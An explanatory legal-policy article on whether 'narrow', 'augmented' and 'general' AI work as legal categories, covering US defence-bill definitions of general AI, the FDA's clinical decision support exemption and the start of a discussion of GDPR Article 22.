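# Narrow, augmented and general AI as legal categories, and expert forecasts of general AI

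## What narrow, augmented and general AI mean, and what a legal category must do

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer systems that do things people need intelligence to do, such as recognising a face, playing chess or drafting a letter. Because the name covers so much, lawyers and policymakers often divide AI into three categories. Narrow AI handles one task or a small family of tasks. Augmented AI, which some writers call augmented intelligence or intelligence augmentation, supports a person who still makes the decision. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), matches people across most cognitive tasks, though writers disagree about how many tasks it must cover, which people it must match and how closely.

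AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world champion at the board game Go in 2017, is narrow AI because it can do nothing but play Go. Software that circles a suspicious patch on a mammogram and leaves the diagnosis to the radiologist is augmented AI. HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is fictional but still the safest example of general AI. It runs a spacecraft, plays chess, reads lips and argues with the crew. Whether today's broadest chatbots qualify as general AI depends on whose definition is used.

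### Where the ideas came from

The contrast between narrow and general AI comes from AI research. The scientists who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 to found the field hoped that machines could simulate every feature of intelligence. Over the next half-century the field mostly produced specialised programs, and by the 2000s a few researchers wanted a name for the original ambition. The physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, and Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin put it in the title of a book in 2007. The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularised "narrow AI" for everything else. The two terms therefore began as a complaint about research priorities and were not designed to help regulators classify products.

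The idea of augmentation is older and developed separately. In 1956 W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), proposed that machines could amplify intelligence much as engines amplify physical power. He reasoned that solving a problem largely means selecting the right answer from many candidates, and that a machine can increase a person's ability to select. Four years later the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described a "man-computer symbiosis" in which people would set the goals and judge the results while computers did the routine work in between. He had tracked his own working hours and found that about 85 percent of his thinking time went on preparing to think, through tasks such as finding data and plotting graphs. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute,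 turned the idea into a research programme with the report *Augmenting Human Intellect*.

Licklider expected machines to outdo the brain at most of its work eventually, and he saw the partnership between people and computers as a stage before general AI. He estimated that this stage would last 15 years, but added that it might last 10 or 500.

### Two scales, not one

Narrow and general describe how much a system can do, while augmented describes the part a person plays when using it. Augmented AI is therefore not a midpoint between narrow and general AI. Every system has a place on both scales, and its place on the second can change without any change to the software. AlphaGo is equally narrow whether it chooses its own moves in a match or suggests moves to a professional in training, but it augments a person only when it suggests moves.

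A radiologist might show a chest scan to a general chatbot and ask whether a shadow on the left lung looks like a tumour. The chatbot can also draft a lease, translate Portuguese and debug code, so its ability is general, though that does not necessarily make it general AI in the full sense. The use is narrow because the radiologist asks one question about one scan. The role is augmenting because the radiologist reads the answer, looks at the scan again and signs the report.

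Now suppose the hospital gets busy and starts sending the chatbot's findings straight to patients. The chatbot's ability and use stay the same, but its role has changed from advising to deciding, and the company that built it may not know. The case is less clear if the radiologist has stopped looking at the scans but still signs every report, which makes the arrangement augmentation on paper.

A legislator who writes a rule for "narrow AI" therefore has to say whether the rule concerns what a system can do or what it is used for. A rule based on ability would cover a dedicated tumour detector but not a chatbot doing the same job. A rule based on use would cover both, but the chatbot might no longer be covered when someone uses it for something else.

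### Who has used the distinction in law

Legal authors have mostly used the distinction to put general AI to one side. Chesterman, in *We, the Robots?*, a book on how states should regulate AI, defines "general" or "strong" AI as a system that can perform any intellectual task a human could. Chesterman then confines the book to narrow AI, meaning systems that apply cognitive functions to specific tasks. (The philosopher John Searle coined "strong AI" in 1980 for a different claim, that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind. Legal writers who treat the two phrases as synonyms risk importing a question about consciousness that no regulator needs to answer.)

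Governments have done the same in strategy papers. Weitzel's *Defining Artificial Intelligence* collects one hundred definitions from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. Hungary's strategy defines AI as narrow AI and treats general AI as too uncertain to apply. Egypt's describes general AI as science fiction and classes every current system as narrow. Luxembourg promises to monitor general AI, and Mauritius defines narrow and general AI without defining AI itself. Equating AI with narrow AI does no harm in a strategy paper, because nobody is fined for misreading one, but a statute that did so would exempt a system for being too capable.

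A submission to Canada's privacy commissioner shows that the distinction between narrow and general AI tends to matter little even where an author spells it out. In early 2020 the commissioner was consulting on whether PIPEDA, the Canadian privacy statute for private business, should define AI. Snyder Caron and Gupta (2020) answered for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in *Response to Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada Consultation Proposals*. They set out narrow and general AI in a passage quoted from Snyder Caron's 2019 article on banking law. Narrow AI there has "very limited, task-specific applications", with AlphaGo as the example. General AI would handle different datasets, ideas and tasks without being confined to one application, and the article reports no significant breakthrough towards it. A footnote cites a news story on when experts expect general AI, and the passage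 then summarises the definitions of AI in the FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act, a US bill.

After that, the submission doesn't use the distinction, and none of its recommendations depends on it. It has no augmented category either, although Snyder Caron and Gupta express a wish that AI should "augment human capacity". They advise against defining AI in the statute because, they argue, any definition would fail to cover the endless ways people can connect algorithms, databases and devices. They would keep the general law technology-neutral and add specific rules for each industry.

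They pay much closer attention to the person's role. They warn that if a law restricts only decisions made solely by machine, a firm can appoint a "token human" to get around it, and that even a conscientious reviewer may start deferring to the system. Psychologists call this automation bias, and it is how the radiologist ends up signing reports on scans nobody has examined.

No statute appears to use all three terms, and none of the definitions in Weitzel's collection does. House Bill 469, a US state bill in that collection, would apply its definition of AI regardless of "non-legally defined classifications such as artificial general intelligence". Legal texts do mention augmentation, but more as a description than a label, and some drafters have deliberately covered both AI that assists people and AI that replaces them. Canada's federal directive on automated decisions, for example, covers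 technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", so it applies whether or not a person reviews the output.

### What a legal definition has to do

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, drew up six requirements for the definition that settles what a regulation covers. Most of them come from higher law that binds the legislator:

- **Not over-inclusive.** The definition must not catch cases that the rule's purpose gives no reason to regulate. This follows from the EU principle of proportionality.
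- **Not under-inclusive.** It must not miss cases that need regulating, or the rule will be ineffective.
- **Precise.** It must be possible to determine clearly whether a given case falls inside.
- **Understandable.** People without expert knowledge should be able to apply it, at least in principle. This and precision rest on the EU principle of legal certainty and on the US vagueness doctrine, which condemns a statute if people of common intelligence have to guess at its meaning.
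- **Practicable.** An official should be able to decide a case with little effort, from information typically to hand.
- **Flexible.** The definition should survive technical progress. This and practicability are matters of good drafting more than of constitutional law.

Schuett then used the list to grade existing definitions of AI and three other ways to draw a boundary: by technical approach (how developers made the system), by application (what people use it for) and by capability (what it can do). "Yes" means the definition meets the requirement.

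| Requirement | "AI" | Technical approach | Application | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | No | No | Yes | No |
| Not under-inclusive | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

Schuett admits that the grades are subjective, but Weitzel's count supports the one in the top left-hand corner. A quarter of the jurisdictions surveyed use definitions broad enough to include a basic calculator, and another third have no definition.

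Some of the other grades look generous, especially the pass that capabilities get for precision. Schuett gives them that pass because many capabilities are all-or-nothing, in the way that a machine either can or cannot move physical objects. Breadth of ability is a matter of degree, so Schuett doubts that anyone can define the generality of general AI well enough for law. Weitzel uses GPT-4 as an example. OpenAI reported that the model had outscored most candidates on the US bar exam (a result that others dispute), but in July 2024 it gave Weitzel a count of two Rs in the word "strawberry". A court would have to decide whether to judge such a system by its best work or its worst. To decide whether the system matches people across most cognitive tasks, the court would also need a list of tasks, a way to weight them and a group of people to compare it with, none of which officials have to hand.

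A test of human likeness also lets in weak programs and can miss powerful machines that work differently from people. For example, ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot whose whole script fitted on a page and a half, persuaded many users that it was intelligent.

Narrow AI fails on the first requirement. A spam filter and a missile's targeting software are both narrow, so a regulator can't judge the danger from the label. Augmented AI does better, because courts know how to ask whether a person made a decision. Schuett lists the ability to make decisions without human involvement under capabilities, and notes that EU data protection law already uses the idea. But the radiologist's case suggests that this is the wrong heading, because who decides depends on how the hospital uses the software, and an inspector who examined only the software would not find that out.

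### The case for regulating uses and risks

Schuett concludes that legislators should stop using "AI" to define a law's scope and start from the risk they want to reduce. They can then combine elements to define a scope that fits that risk, as in a rule for "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning" (learning from labelled examples). An inspector can check every part of that phrase. Schuett revised the paper after the European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, and calls the proposal's definition of AI an "empty shell". The substance was in the annexes, which listed techniques and high-risk applications.

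Others have reached similar conclusions for different reasons. In *Nudging Robots*, Guihot, Matthew and Suzor (2017) argue that regulators with few resources should classify AI applications by risk and deal with the riskiest first. A contributor to *Business Law Today* proposes dividing AI into eight functional groups, because deepfakes and driverless taxis raise unrelated legal problems and a chess program may raise none.

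The most radical version leaves the technology out of the statute. Nicholas P. Garcia argues for it in the closing chapter of *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook for legislators by Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026). Garcia argues that discrimination, unsafe products and deception existed before AI, and that a law against them can often do without a definition of AI. Even when drafters do define AI, accompanying terms such as "deployer" or "consequential decision" often determine who has to do what. Garcia also warns against writing the technology of the day into law. US legislators once drafted telecommunications law around circuit-switched voice calls, and packet-switched data networks were hard to classify under it when they appeared.

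One objection is that laws often use vague words and courts work out their meaning case by case. Schuett replies that some words are vaguer than others, that "AI" is among the vaguest, and that leaving its meaning to judges only hands them the same problem. Weitzel thinks a universal legal definition of AI is probably impossible but is less worried, because drafters can choose whether to err by covering too much or too little. A rule on autonomous weapons should cover too much, because developers would engineer around a narrow definition. A telemarketing rule should cover too little, because a few more sales calls do less damage than new compliance costs for every app developer.

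A better objection to regulating AI by use is that some duties have to fall on the maker before there is a use to classify. The maker of a general chatbot, unlike the maker of a tumour detector, does not know what it will be used for. Adams and colleagues liken the move from narrow to general systems to the step from a calculator to a general-purpose computer, because developers find it harder to forecast what others will do with their systems as the range of possible outputs grows. But a hospital that later uses a model cannot test it for dangerous abilities before its release, or guard the developer's copy against theft. That is the reasoning behind categories such as the EU's general-purpose AI model, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks but need not match human performance.

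This objection rules out a scheme based only on uses, but it does not make "general AI" a workable legal term. Early duties need a trigger that an official can check before release, and human-level breadth is among the hardest things to check at that point. Schuett suggests defining capabilities that might lead to general AI, such as recursive self-improvement, "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". Taken literally, that definition covers a spam filter that keeps learning from its mistakes. Numerical thresholds are easier to check, but Weitzel points out that a legislator who writes one into law has to guess in advance which measure will track the power of future systems.

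### How to read a timeline

Anyone drafting a rule for general AI will also want to know when it might arrive. An estimate of this is called a timeline, and is best stated as probabilities by given years, such as 10 percent by 2030, 50 percent by 2040 and 80 percent by 2070. The year by which the forecaster gives the event a 50 percent chance, here 2040, is the median year. This forecaster thinks it as likely as not that general AI will arrive after 2040, and sees a 20 percent chance that it will not have arrived by 2070, so the median year should not be read as a predicted arrival date. For a group, such as AI researchers answering a survey, the reported median year may be the middle person's answer or the point where an averaged curve crosses 50 percent. All these figures depend on how the question defines the event. If one definition requires everything another does and more, it cannot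 have a higher probability by any given year, or an earlier median year. The same forecaster might consistently say 2030 for software that matches office workers at most desk tasks and 2050 for machines that do every job better and more cheaply than people. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Weitzel jokes that this would put the arrival of general AI in the Victorian era, because machines had taken over most of the valuable work of 1700 by 1901. The joke ignores the requirement that the systems be highly autonomous, which a steel plough is not, but it does show that the definition needs to specify the date of its list of jobs.

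## Narrow and general AI in US federal bills and statutes

Since 2017, US senators have twice introduced a bill that defined general AI and contrasted it with narrow AI. Both times, Congress later enacted much of the bill's other wording in a defence act but left out those definitions.

The first bill was the U.S. Senate's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (2017). Most of its definition of AI reappeared in section 238(g) of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2019. The NDAA is the annual law that sets policy for the US military. Kraus (2026) reports in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has been passed as part of the NDAA. The second bill was the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), which Senator Mike Rounds introduced in July 2025. Much of it became part of the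 U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), which became law in December 2025.

| Text | Status | AI | General AI | Narrow AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUTURE of AI Act, December 2017 | Never passed | Five-part definition | Defined | Defined by examples |
| Section 238(g), August 2018 | Law | Close variant of the five parts | Absent | Absent |
| S. 2604, July 2025 | Bill | Not defined | Defined | Mentioned as a contrast |
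| Section 1535, December 2025 | Law | Borrowed from section 238(g) | Used but not defined | Absent |

### The five-part definition

The sponsors of the 2017 bill, Senators Cantwell, Young and Markey, wanted the Secretary of Commerce to appoint a committee with 19 voting members to study AI. Its subjects ranged from jobs and bias to rural communities, and it would have had 540 days to report. A committee with a remit that wide needed a wide definition of AI, and the sponsors wrote one in five parts. Section 238(g) rearranges them slightly. A system or technique counts as AI under the 2018 act if it fits any one of these descriptions:

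1. It copes with changing and unpredictable conditions without much human oversight, or gets better with experience of data.
2. It solves tasks that call for human-like abilities, such as perception, planning or physical action.
3. Its makers designed it to think or act like a human.
4. It is a set of techniques, such as machine learning, designed to approximate a cognitive task.
5. Its makers designed it to act rationally, as with a robot that pursues goals by perceiving, planning and acting.

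Congress dropped two passages from the 2017 version. One counted systems as AI if they could pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. The other set a sliding scale, under which the more human-like a system was at its tasks, the more it used AI. A court would have struggled to apply that scale because a statute either covers a system or doesn't. The 2018 act also based some of the tests on a system's design instead of its behaviour. Systems that "act rationally" became systems "designed to act rationally", and an official can look for evidence of that aim in the developer's documents.

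The resulting definition is still very broad. In *Everything Is Not Terminator*, a commentary on the 2017 bill, Weaver (2018) remarked that a good lawyer could argue that a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, meets the phrase about unpredictable circumstances. The 2018 act kept the phrase. The mention of human oversight in Part 1 does not separate augmented AI from the rest, because supervised software can qualify under any of the other parts. The definition therefore covers both systems that advise an officer and systems that replace one.

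In the handbook by Adams and colleagues, Mark Dalton reviews section 238(g) and finds that the section's broad definition of AI suited its original purpose. The Pentagon needed a common term for planning and budgeting across a huge bureaucracy, and this one let it track AI spending and put a senior official in charge of all its AI work. Dividing AI into narrow and general would have added nothing, because the official's job covered both.

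Dalton is much more critical of section 238(g) as a model for regulation. Part 4 could cover basic statistical models and rule-based software, and the act does not specify how much human oversight is "significant". The vagueness also encourages "AI washing", the practice of labelling ordinary software as AI to win money or prestige. Courts have done little to interpret the definition, so these problems remain largely untested. Dalton takes the five parts as a sign that the Defense Department thought hard about how broad AI is, but most of the wording had appeared in a bill about a civilian advisory committee eight months before the defence act became law.

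### What it would take to meet the 2017 definition

The 2017 bill defined general AI as a "notional future artificial intelligence system" with "apparently intelligent behavior" at least as advanced as a person's "across the range of cognitive, emotional, and social behaviors".

Taken literally, "notional future" makes the definition impossible to meet, since any system brought before a court already exists. A judge would probably treat the words as a comment on the technology of 2017. "Apparently intelligent" is better drafting because it lets a tester judge a system by what it does, without having to decide whether it understands or feels anything.

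The cognitive part of the test calls for exams and samples of real work, with people doing the same tasks for comparison. The bill does not specify who those people should be, which matters because a system might match the average adult at tax law but not a tax lawyer.

The words "emotional, and social behaviors" are harder to turn into a test. To test emotional behaviour, a tester could have people in distress talk to the system and to a human counsellor, without knowing which is which, and compare how well each responds. To test social behaviour, the tester could have the system negotiate a contract or run a team. But an hour's conversation is poor evidence of how a system would behave over a year of friendship or management, and there is no agreed score for matching "a person".

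The range also seems to mean the whole range, so a system with one serious gap would not qualify. That may suit a committee studying jobs, because nurses and teachers need emotional and social skills. It would be a poor definition for a defence ministry, because software that planned cyberattacks better than any officer would fall outside the category if it were very bad at comforting grieving people.

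The same bill defined narrow AI as a system that "addresses specific application areas", such as games of strategy, translation, self-driving vehicles and image recognition. A chess program clearly fits this definition. A chatbot that plays chess, translates and drafts leases is too broad for it, but isn't general AI either if its social behaviour falls short of a person's. The two definitions therefore don't cover every system, and today's chatbots may well meet neither.

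The gap would have done no harm, because the committee would have had the same work without either definition. Outside the definitions, the bill used the two terms only once, where it directed the committee to advise on the development of both. The list of topics that followed was about AI as a whole.

That is a better reason for calling the distinction unnecessary than the one Weaver gave in 2018. He thought it "nice but unnecessary" because the bill placed general AI in a notional future, which he took to mean "not happening any time soon". A law that leaves something out because of a forecast needs revising when the forecast changes, and by 2025 Congress was ordering the Pentagon to plan for general AI. The expectation that general AI is far off is also a weak objection to a bill about preparation, because preparation has to come before the event.

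### What it would take to meet the 2025 definition

S. 2604 omits the emotional and social tests. It defines general AI as systems with the "potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks" and distinguishes them from narrow systems "designed for specific tasks in defined domains".

The phrase "potential to" causes the most trouble, because it can mean at least two things. It might refer to ability that a finished system already has but doesn't show in ordinary use, which engineers can look for by giving the system better tools, clearer instructions and several attempts at each task. Or it might refer to what the system could do after further training, in which case the evidence would be a projection from earlier models, and a company could own general AI before its system matched human performance on any task. On either reading, a developer would find it hard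 to show that its model fell outside the definition, because a system that fails a test today may still have the potential to pass it.

Whether a system matches people on "most cognitive tasks" depends on how the tasks are divided, and the bill has no fixed list of tasks. Suppose an agency lists 100 tasks and a system matches people on 60 of them, so it counts as general AI. The agency then decides that the 40 failed tasks were too broad and splits each in two, so that "manage a project" becomes "plan a project" and "supervise the people doing it". If the system fails both halves every time, the same system now passes 60 of 140 tasks, or 43 percent, and no longer counts as general AI. The bill also does not specify which group of people the system should be compared with.

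The contrast with narrow AI adds a test of what the developer designed the system to do, and the developer's specifications and marketing would be evidence of this. It usually excludes only systems that already fall short on ability. AlphaGo, for example, can't match people on most cognitive tasks, whatever its makers designed it for. The design test might matter when a company adapts a broadly capable model for a single job, such as choosing targets. The company could argue that the product was narrow because the company had designed it for a specific task in a defined domain, even if the model kept most of its other abilities.

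The 2017 definition is more demanding than the 2025 one. A system that equalled a person across the whole range of cognitive, emotional and social behaviour would almost certainly meet the 2025 definition, but many systems could meet the 2025 definition without doing so. A forecaster should therefore give a later median year for the 2017 definition. If "potential" in the 2025 definition includes what further training might add, a system could meet that definition years before any system performs at the level it describes, and some people would say one already has.

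### Why section 1535 can do without a definition

An earlier version of the fiscal 2026 defence bill included the definition from S. 2604, as Kraus notes, but the enacted text contains no definition. Rounds had proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee", but Congress widened the subject and created an "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee". DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) described that committee's subject as general AI "and other advanced AI capabilities".

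The committee has to write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve" general AI. It also has to analyse which technologies could lead to general AI, assess what adversaries are doing, and draw up an AI adoption strategy that preserves appropriate human decision-making and covers how people could override a system. Almost every task in S. 2604 depended on the term "artificial general intelligence", but section 1535 mostly uses general AI as an example within a larger group, so the committee can do much of its work without deciding where general AI begins.

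If the committee chooses a poor definition, the result is a poor report. Congress can complain, ask for another or ignore it, and nobody is fined. The duties that Congress might want to enforce don't depend on the term. The Secretary of Defense had to set up the committee by April 1, 2026, the committee must meet at least once every three months, and its report is due by January 31, 2027. Anyone with access to the minutes can check whether these requirements were met.

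Suppose a later act fined any contractor $1 million for connecting "artificial general intelligence" to a weapons network without permission. A contractor sells a model that writes code better than most engineers but loses track of what it is doing in month-long projects. The contractor's lawyers would have no statutory test for whether the model is artificial general intelligence, and two honest inspectors could disagree. The US vagueness doctrine addresses this problem, and it underlies Schuett's requirements that a legal definition be precise and understandable.

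US law does contain penalties that depend on undefined words. The Sherman Act of 1890 made contracts "in restraint of trade" a crime without defining the phrase, but judges already had a body of common law on restraint of trade and have spent more than a century adding to it. General AI has no comparable case law. When a statute leaves a word undefined, courts usually start with its ordinary meaning, but the ordinary meaning of AI terms is unstable. "Superintelligence" usually means AI that far exceeds people. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that President Trump relabelled artificial intelligence in general as "Super intelligence" in September 2026. The Pentagon's chief AI office adopted the term in November, changing its name but not its mission (Military AI, 2026, *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'*). A judge looking up current usage would find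 the word applied both to AI that far exceeds people and to AI of any kind, including spam filters.

Congress could let an agency write the definition. The 2017 bill went further and let its advisory committee revise the statutory definitions. Weaver admired that provision and wanted any future AI regulator to have the same power. The power is harmless for an advisory committee, because it changes only what the members study. A regulator that used it would change who has to obey the law, so Congress would need to set limits and require public notice. In the introduction to the handbook by Adams and colleagues, Nicholas P. Garcia argues that Congress can no longer leave such choices to agencies, because the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. This overstates the decision's effect, since Congress can still expressly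 delegate the power to define a term. If Congress leaves the term undefined without delegating that power, the courts will decide what it means.

Congress did write a definition when the same defence act required officials to assess particular systems. Section 1533 orders the Pentagon to assess its "major" AI systems by January 1, 2028. A major system is one that at least 500 people in the department use each year, excluding systems still confined to research or testing. Officials can check the number of users from user accounts. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that the definition may miss some of the most powerful systems, which could have only a few users or still be in development.

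Leaving the term undefined causes a problem even in a study. Section 1535 calls for forecasts of the technologies that could lead to general AI "across multiple time horizons". Those forecasts will depend on how the committee defines general AI, so Congress will be able to use them only if the committee explains which definition it chose.

In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan offered an amendment to the next defence bill that would have added a definition of general AI to section 238, alongside the 2018 definition of AI (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). The definition described systems that "match or exceed human expert performance across a wide variety of domains", including chemical and biological applications, offensive hacking, persuasion, research and self-improvement.

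This definition is easier to test than the one in S. 2604, because it drops "potential", names the comparison group and lists some of the tasks. Evaluators can ask an AI system and a group of professional hackers to break into the same network. But the list also includes "model autonomy", and it is hard to say who the human experts in that would be. It is also unclear how many domains make "a wide variety", or whether a system must pass in every domain listed. The amendment would also have required the Pentagon to write internal definitions of "tiers" of general AI, which might have been more useful to planners than a single threshold. The compromise bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated December 8, 2026, has no such section in Title II, where Harrigan wanted to put it.

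### What the steering committee has done

Basumallik and colleagues found nothing published by June 30, 2026 that showed whether the Pentagon had set up the committee by the April deadline or whether the committee had met, and no later announcement appears to have answered either question. The committee could be active without any public record, because the act doesn't require the Pentagon to tell Congress or the public about either step.

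The Deputy Secretary of Defense chairs the body jointly with the country's second-ranking military officer, and its members include the second-in-command of each armed service. But Basumallik and colleagues note that Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own, and that it may meet only three or four times before its report is due. They worry that its busy members will delegate the work to subordinates, who may write a report that satisfies the statute but puts off the difficult disagreements.

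The Pentagon has also struggled to staff related work. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, examined a separate office that has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022. That office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

At least one senator has tried to keep the committee's work going. *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reproduces a March 3 letter in which Banks asked Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth for a staff briefing within 60 days and suggested questions for the committee. These included how far Chinese models trail American ones, whether AI could speed up AI research enough to give one country a lasting lead, and how the United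 States would detect a secret data centre from its power use, cooling or chip purchases. The committee could work on all of these without agreeing on a definition of general AI.

Section 1535 requires the Deputy Secretary to publish the unclassified part of the report, so outsiders should be able to see which definition the committee used, if any. The committee then continues until December 31, 2027, but the act sets no further deliverables for those last 11 months. Basumallik and colleagues think this period could matter more than the report if Congress presses the Pentagon to act on the committee's findings.

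## Rules that turn on a human making the decision: clinical software and credit scores

Congress could leave general AI undefined because nobody's costs depended on the term, but companies' costs do depend on whether a person or a machine makes a decision. Legislators have been writing rules about that for years, usually without the word "augmented". In the United States, some software that advises doctors is not regulated as a medical device. European Union law bars firms from leaving certain decisions about people entirely to a machine unless an exception applies. Both rules give firms a reason to put a person between the software and the result, or at least to say they have.

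### The US exemption for software that advises clinicians

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software counts as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The maker may then need the FDA's permission before selling it. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some "clinical decision support" software out of the definition. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, explains the four criteria. Software has to meet all of them:

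1. The maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. The maker intends it to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
3. The maker intends it to support or give recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
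4. The maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, and not to rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

The fourth criterion comes close to a legal definition of augmented AI, and a doctor's signature alone does not satisfy it. The FDA recommends that the maker identify the software's users, patients and inputs, and describe in plain language how it built and tested the algorithm and whose data it used. For each patient, the software should point out anything missing or unusual in the record. A maker can choose another method if the doctor can still review the basis for the advice.

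Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion even if it explains its advice well, because the FDA thinks a doctor is unlikely to have time to read the explanation. A program that scans records for signs of sepsis and sounds an alarm is therefore a device, even though a doctor decides how to respond. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, which can lead a doctor to follow bad advice or to miss a problem because no alert appeared.

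The first criterion concerns what the software analyses, regardless of who makes the decision. Software that marks mammograms for a radiologist is augmented AI, but it counts as a device because it analyses an image. The exemption therefore covers only some augmented AI, mostly software that works from written records.

### One product, four criteria

One of the FDA's examples is a program that reads a patient's medical record after her annual mammogram and lists follow-up options for her doctor. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites.

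The program passes the first criterion because it reads the radiologist's written report, not the mammogram. An added feature that measured a lump on the scan would be a device. The program passes the second criterion because a radiologist's report is ordinary medical information, of the kind doctors discuss with each other. It passes the third because it gives a doctor a list of options to consider. A version for patients would fail because the exemption covers only advice to professionals.

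The FDA concludes that the program is a device because it fails the fourth criterion, even though the decision is not urgent and the doctor has the time and training to check the advice. The maker has not told the doctor exactly which parts of the record the program uses. It has also not explained how the training and test cases differed in site, ethnicity or breast density, so the doctor can't judge whether the results apply to her own patients. The program also doesn't show which facts about this patient most influenced the list.

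By contrast, a program that lists treatments for kidney failure passes. It names the guidelines it follows, shows how the patient's details match their criteria and reports any missing data. The maker of the mammogram program could probably fix all three faults without changing any of its recommendations.

This makes the exemption fairly easy to apply. An official can read the label, look at the screen and compare both with the FDA's list, which meets Schuett's requirement of practicability. But every criterion depends on what the maker intends rather than what doctors do, so the program keeps its exemption even if the doctors at a busy hospital accept the first option it lists every time. Congress did let the health secretary bring software back under device law after finding that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

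Language models make the fourth criterion harder to interpret. Evans and Ossorio (2018), in *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures*, had already asked whether software could explain itself in terms a doctor can understand. A language model can always produce a fluent explanation, but that explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. The doctor can still check the guideline the model cites against the patient's chart. A language model can meet the criterion if "the basis" means evidence that would justify the recommendation, but probably no large model can if it means the computation behind the recommendation. The FDA's recommendations reflect both meanings, since they include sources and an account of how the software applied its logic to the patient.

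### How the FDA moved the line in 2026

The FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, interpreted the third criterion strictly. It treated software that gave one specific answer, instead of a list, as directing the doctor rather than supporting her. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports complaints that the agency had imposed conditions with no clear basis in the statute. In the Senate HELP Committee's *Letter to FDA on Clinical Decision Support* (2024), Senator Bill Cassidy asked what evidence the agency had reviewed on automation bias and whether it had any reports of patient harm.

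The FDA issued new guidance on January 6, 2026 and a corrected version on January 29. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley, calls the updates incremental. The FDA still says that a single, specific output fails the third criterion, but under the most important update, it will not enforce device law if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A program can therefore recommend one particular antibiotic, or estimate a patient's future risk of heart disease, without FDA review.

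If the same heart program predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it is a device and the FDA will enforce its device rules. The guidance sets no general time cut-off, so the maker of a program that predicts events over the next month has to argue from the guidance's examples. A promise not to enforce is also weaker than an exemption, because the antibiotic program is still legally a device and the FDA could change its policy without going back to Congress.

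The agency kept its warning about automation bias, for which it cites only a 2004 conference paper on time-critical systems, published by an aerospace institute. Much better evidence now exists, some of it from doctors.

### Why the American Medical Association prefers "augmented"

The American Medical Association (AMA) uses the word "augmented", which Congress left out. Its first policy on AI, passed in June 2018, called the subject "augmented intelligence". Becker's Hospital Review's *Why AMA refers to ‘augmented intelligence,’ not ‘artificial intelligence,’ in new policy* traces the choice to a report to the association's trustees the month before. According to that report, "artificial intelligence" was an acceptable name for the computing methods, but "augmented" suited health care better because the aim was to improve clinicians' decisions by combining them with those methods. The AMA's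 *Augmented intelligence in medicine* still explains the term as a focus on AI's assistive role and on designs that enhance human intelligence instead of replacing it.

HealthExec's *AMA passes policy recommendations on AI* quotes Jesse Ehrenfeld, then an AMA board member, as saying that augmented intelligence and an "irreplaceable human clinician" could together outperform either alone. As an association of doctors, the AMA has an obvious interest in calling them irreplaceable, but the claim about performance is clear enough to test.

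The AMA's term would work poorly as a legal category. It describes how the association wants people to design and use AI, so an inspector could not use it to tell one product from another. The AMA doesn't use it that way either. When it set out its views on regulating generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) in August 2026, it asked the FDA for oversight based on risk.

### Credit scores and Article 22

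Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A firm may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on contract or consent, the person has at least the right to have a human step in, to give their side and to contest the decision.

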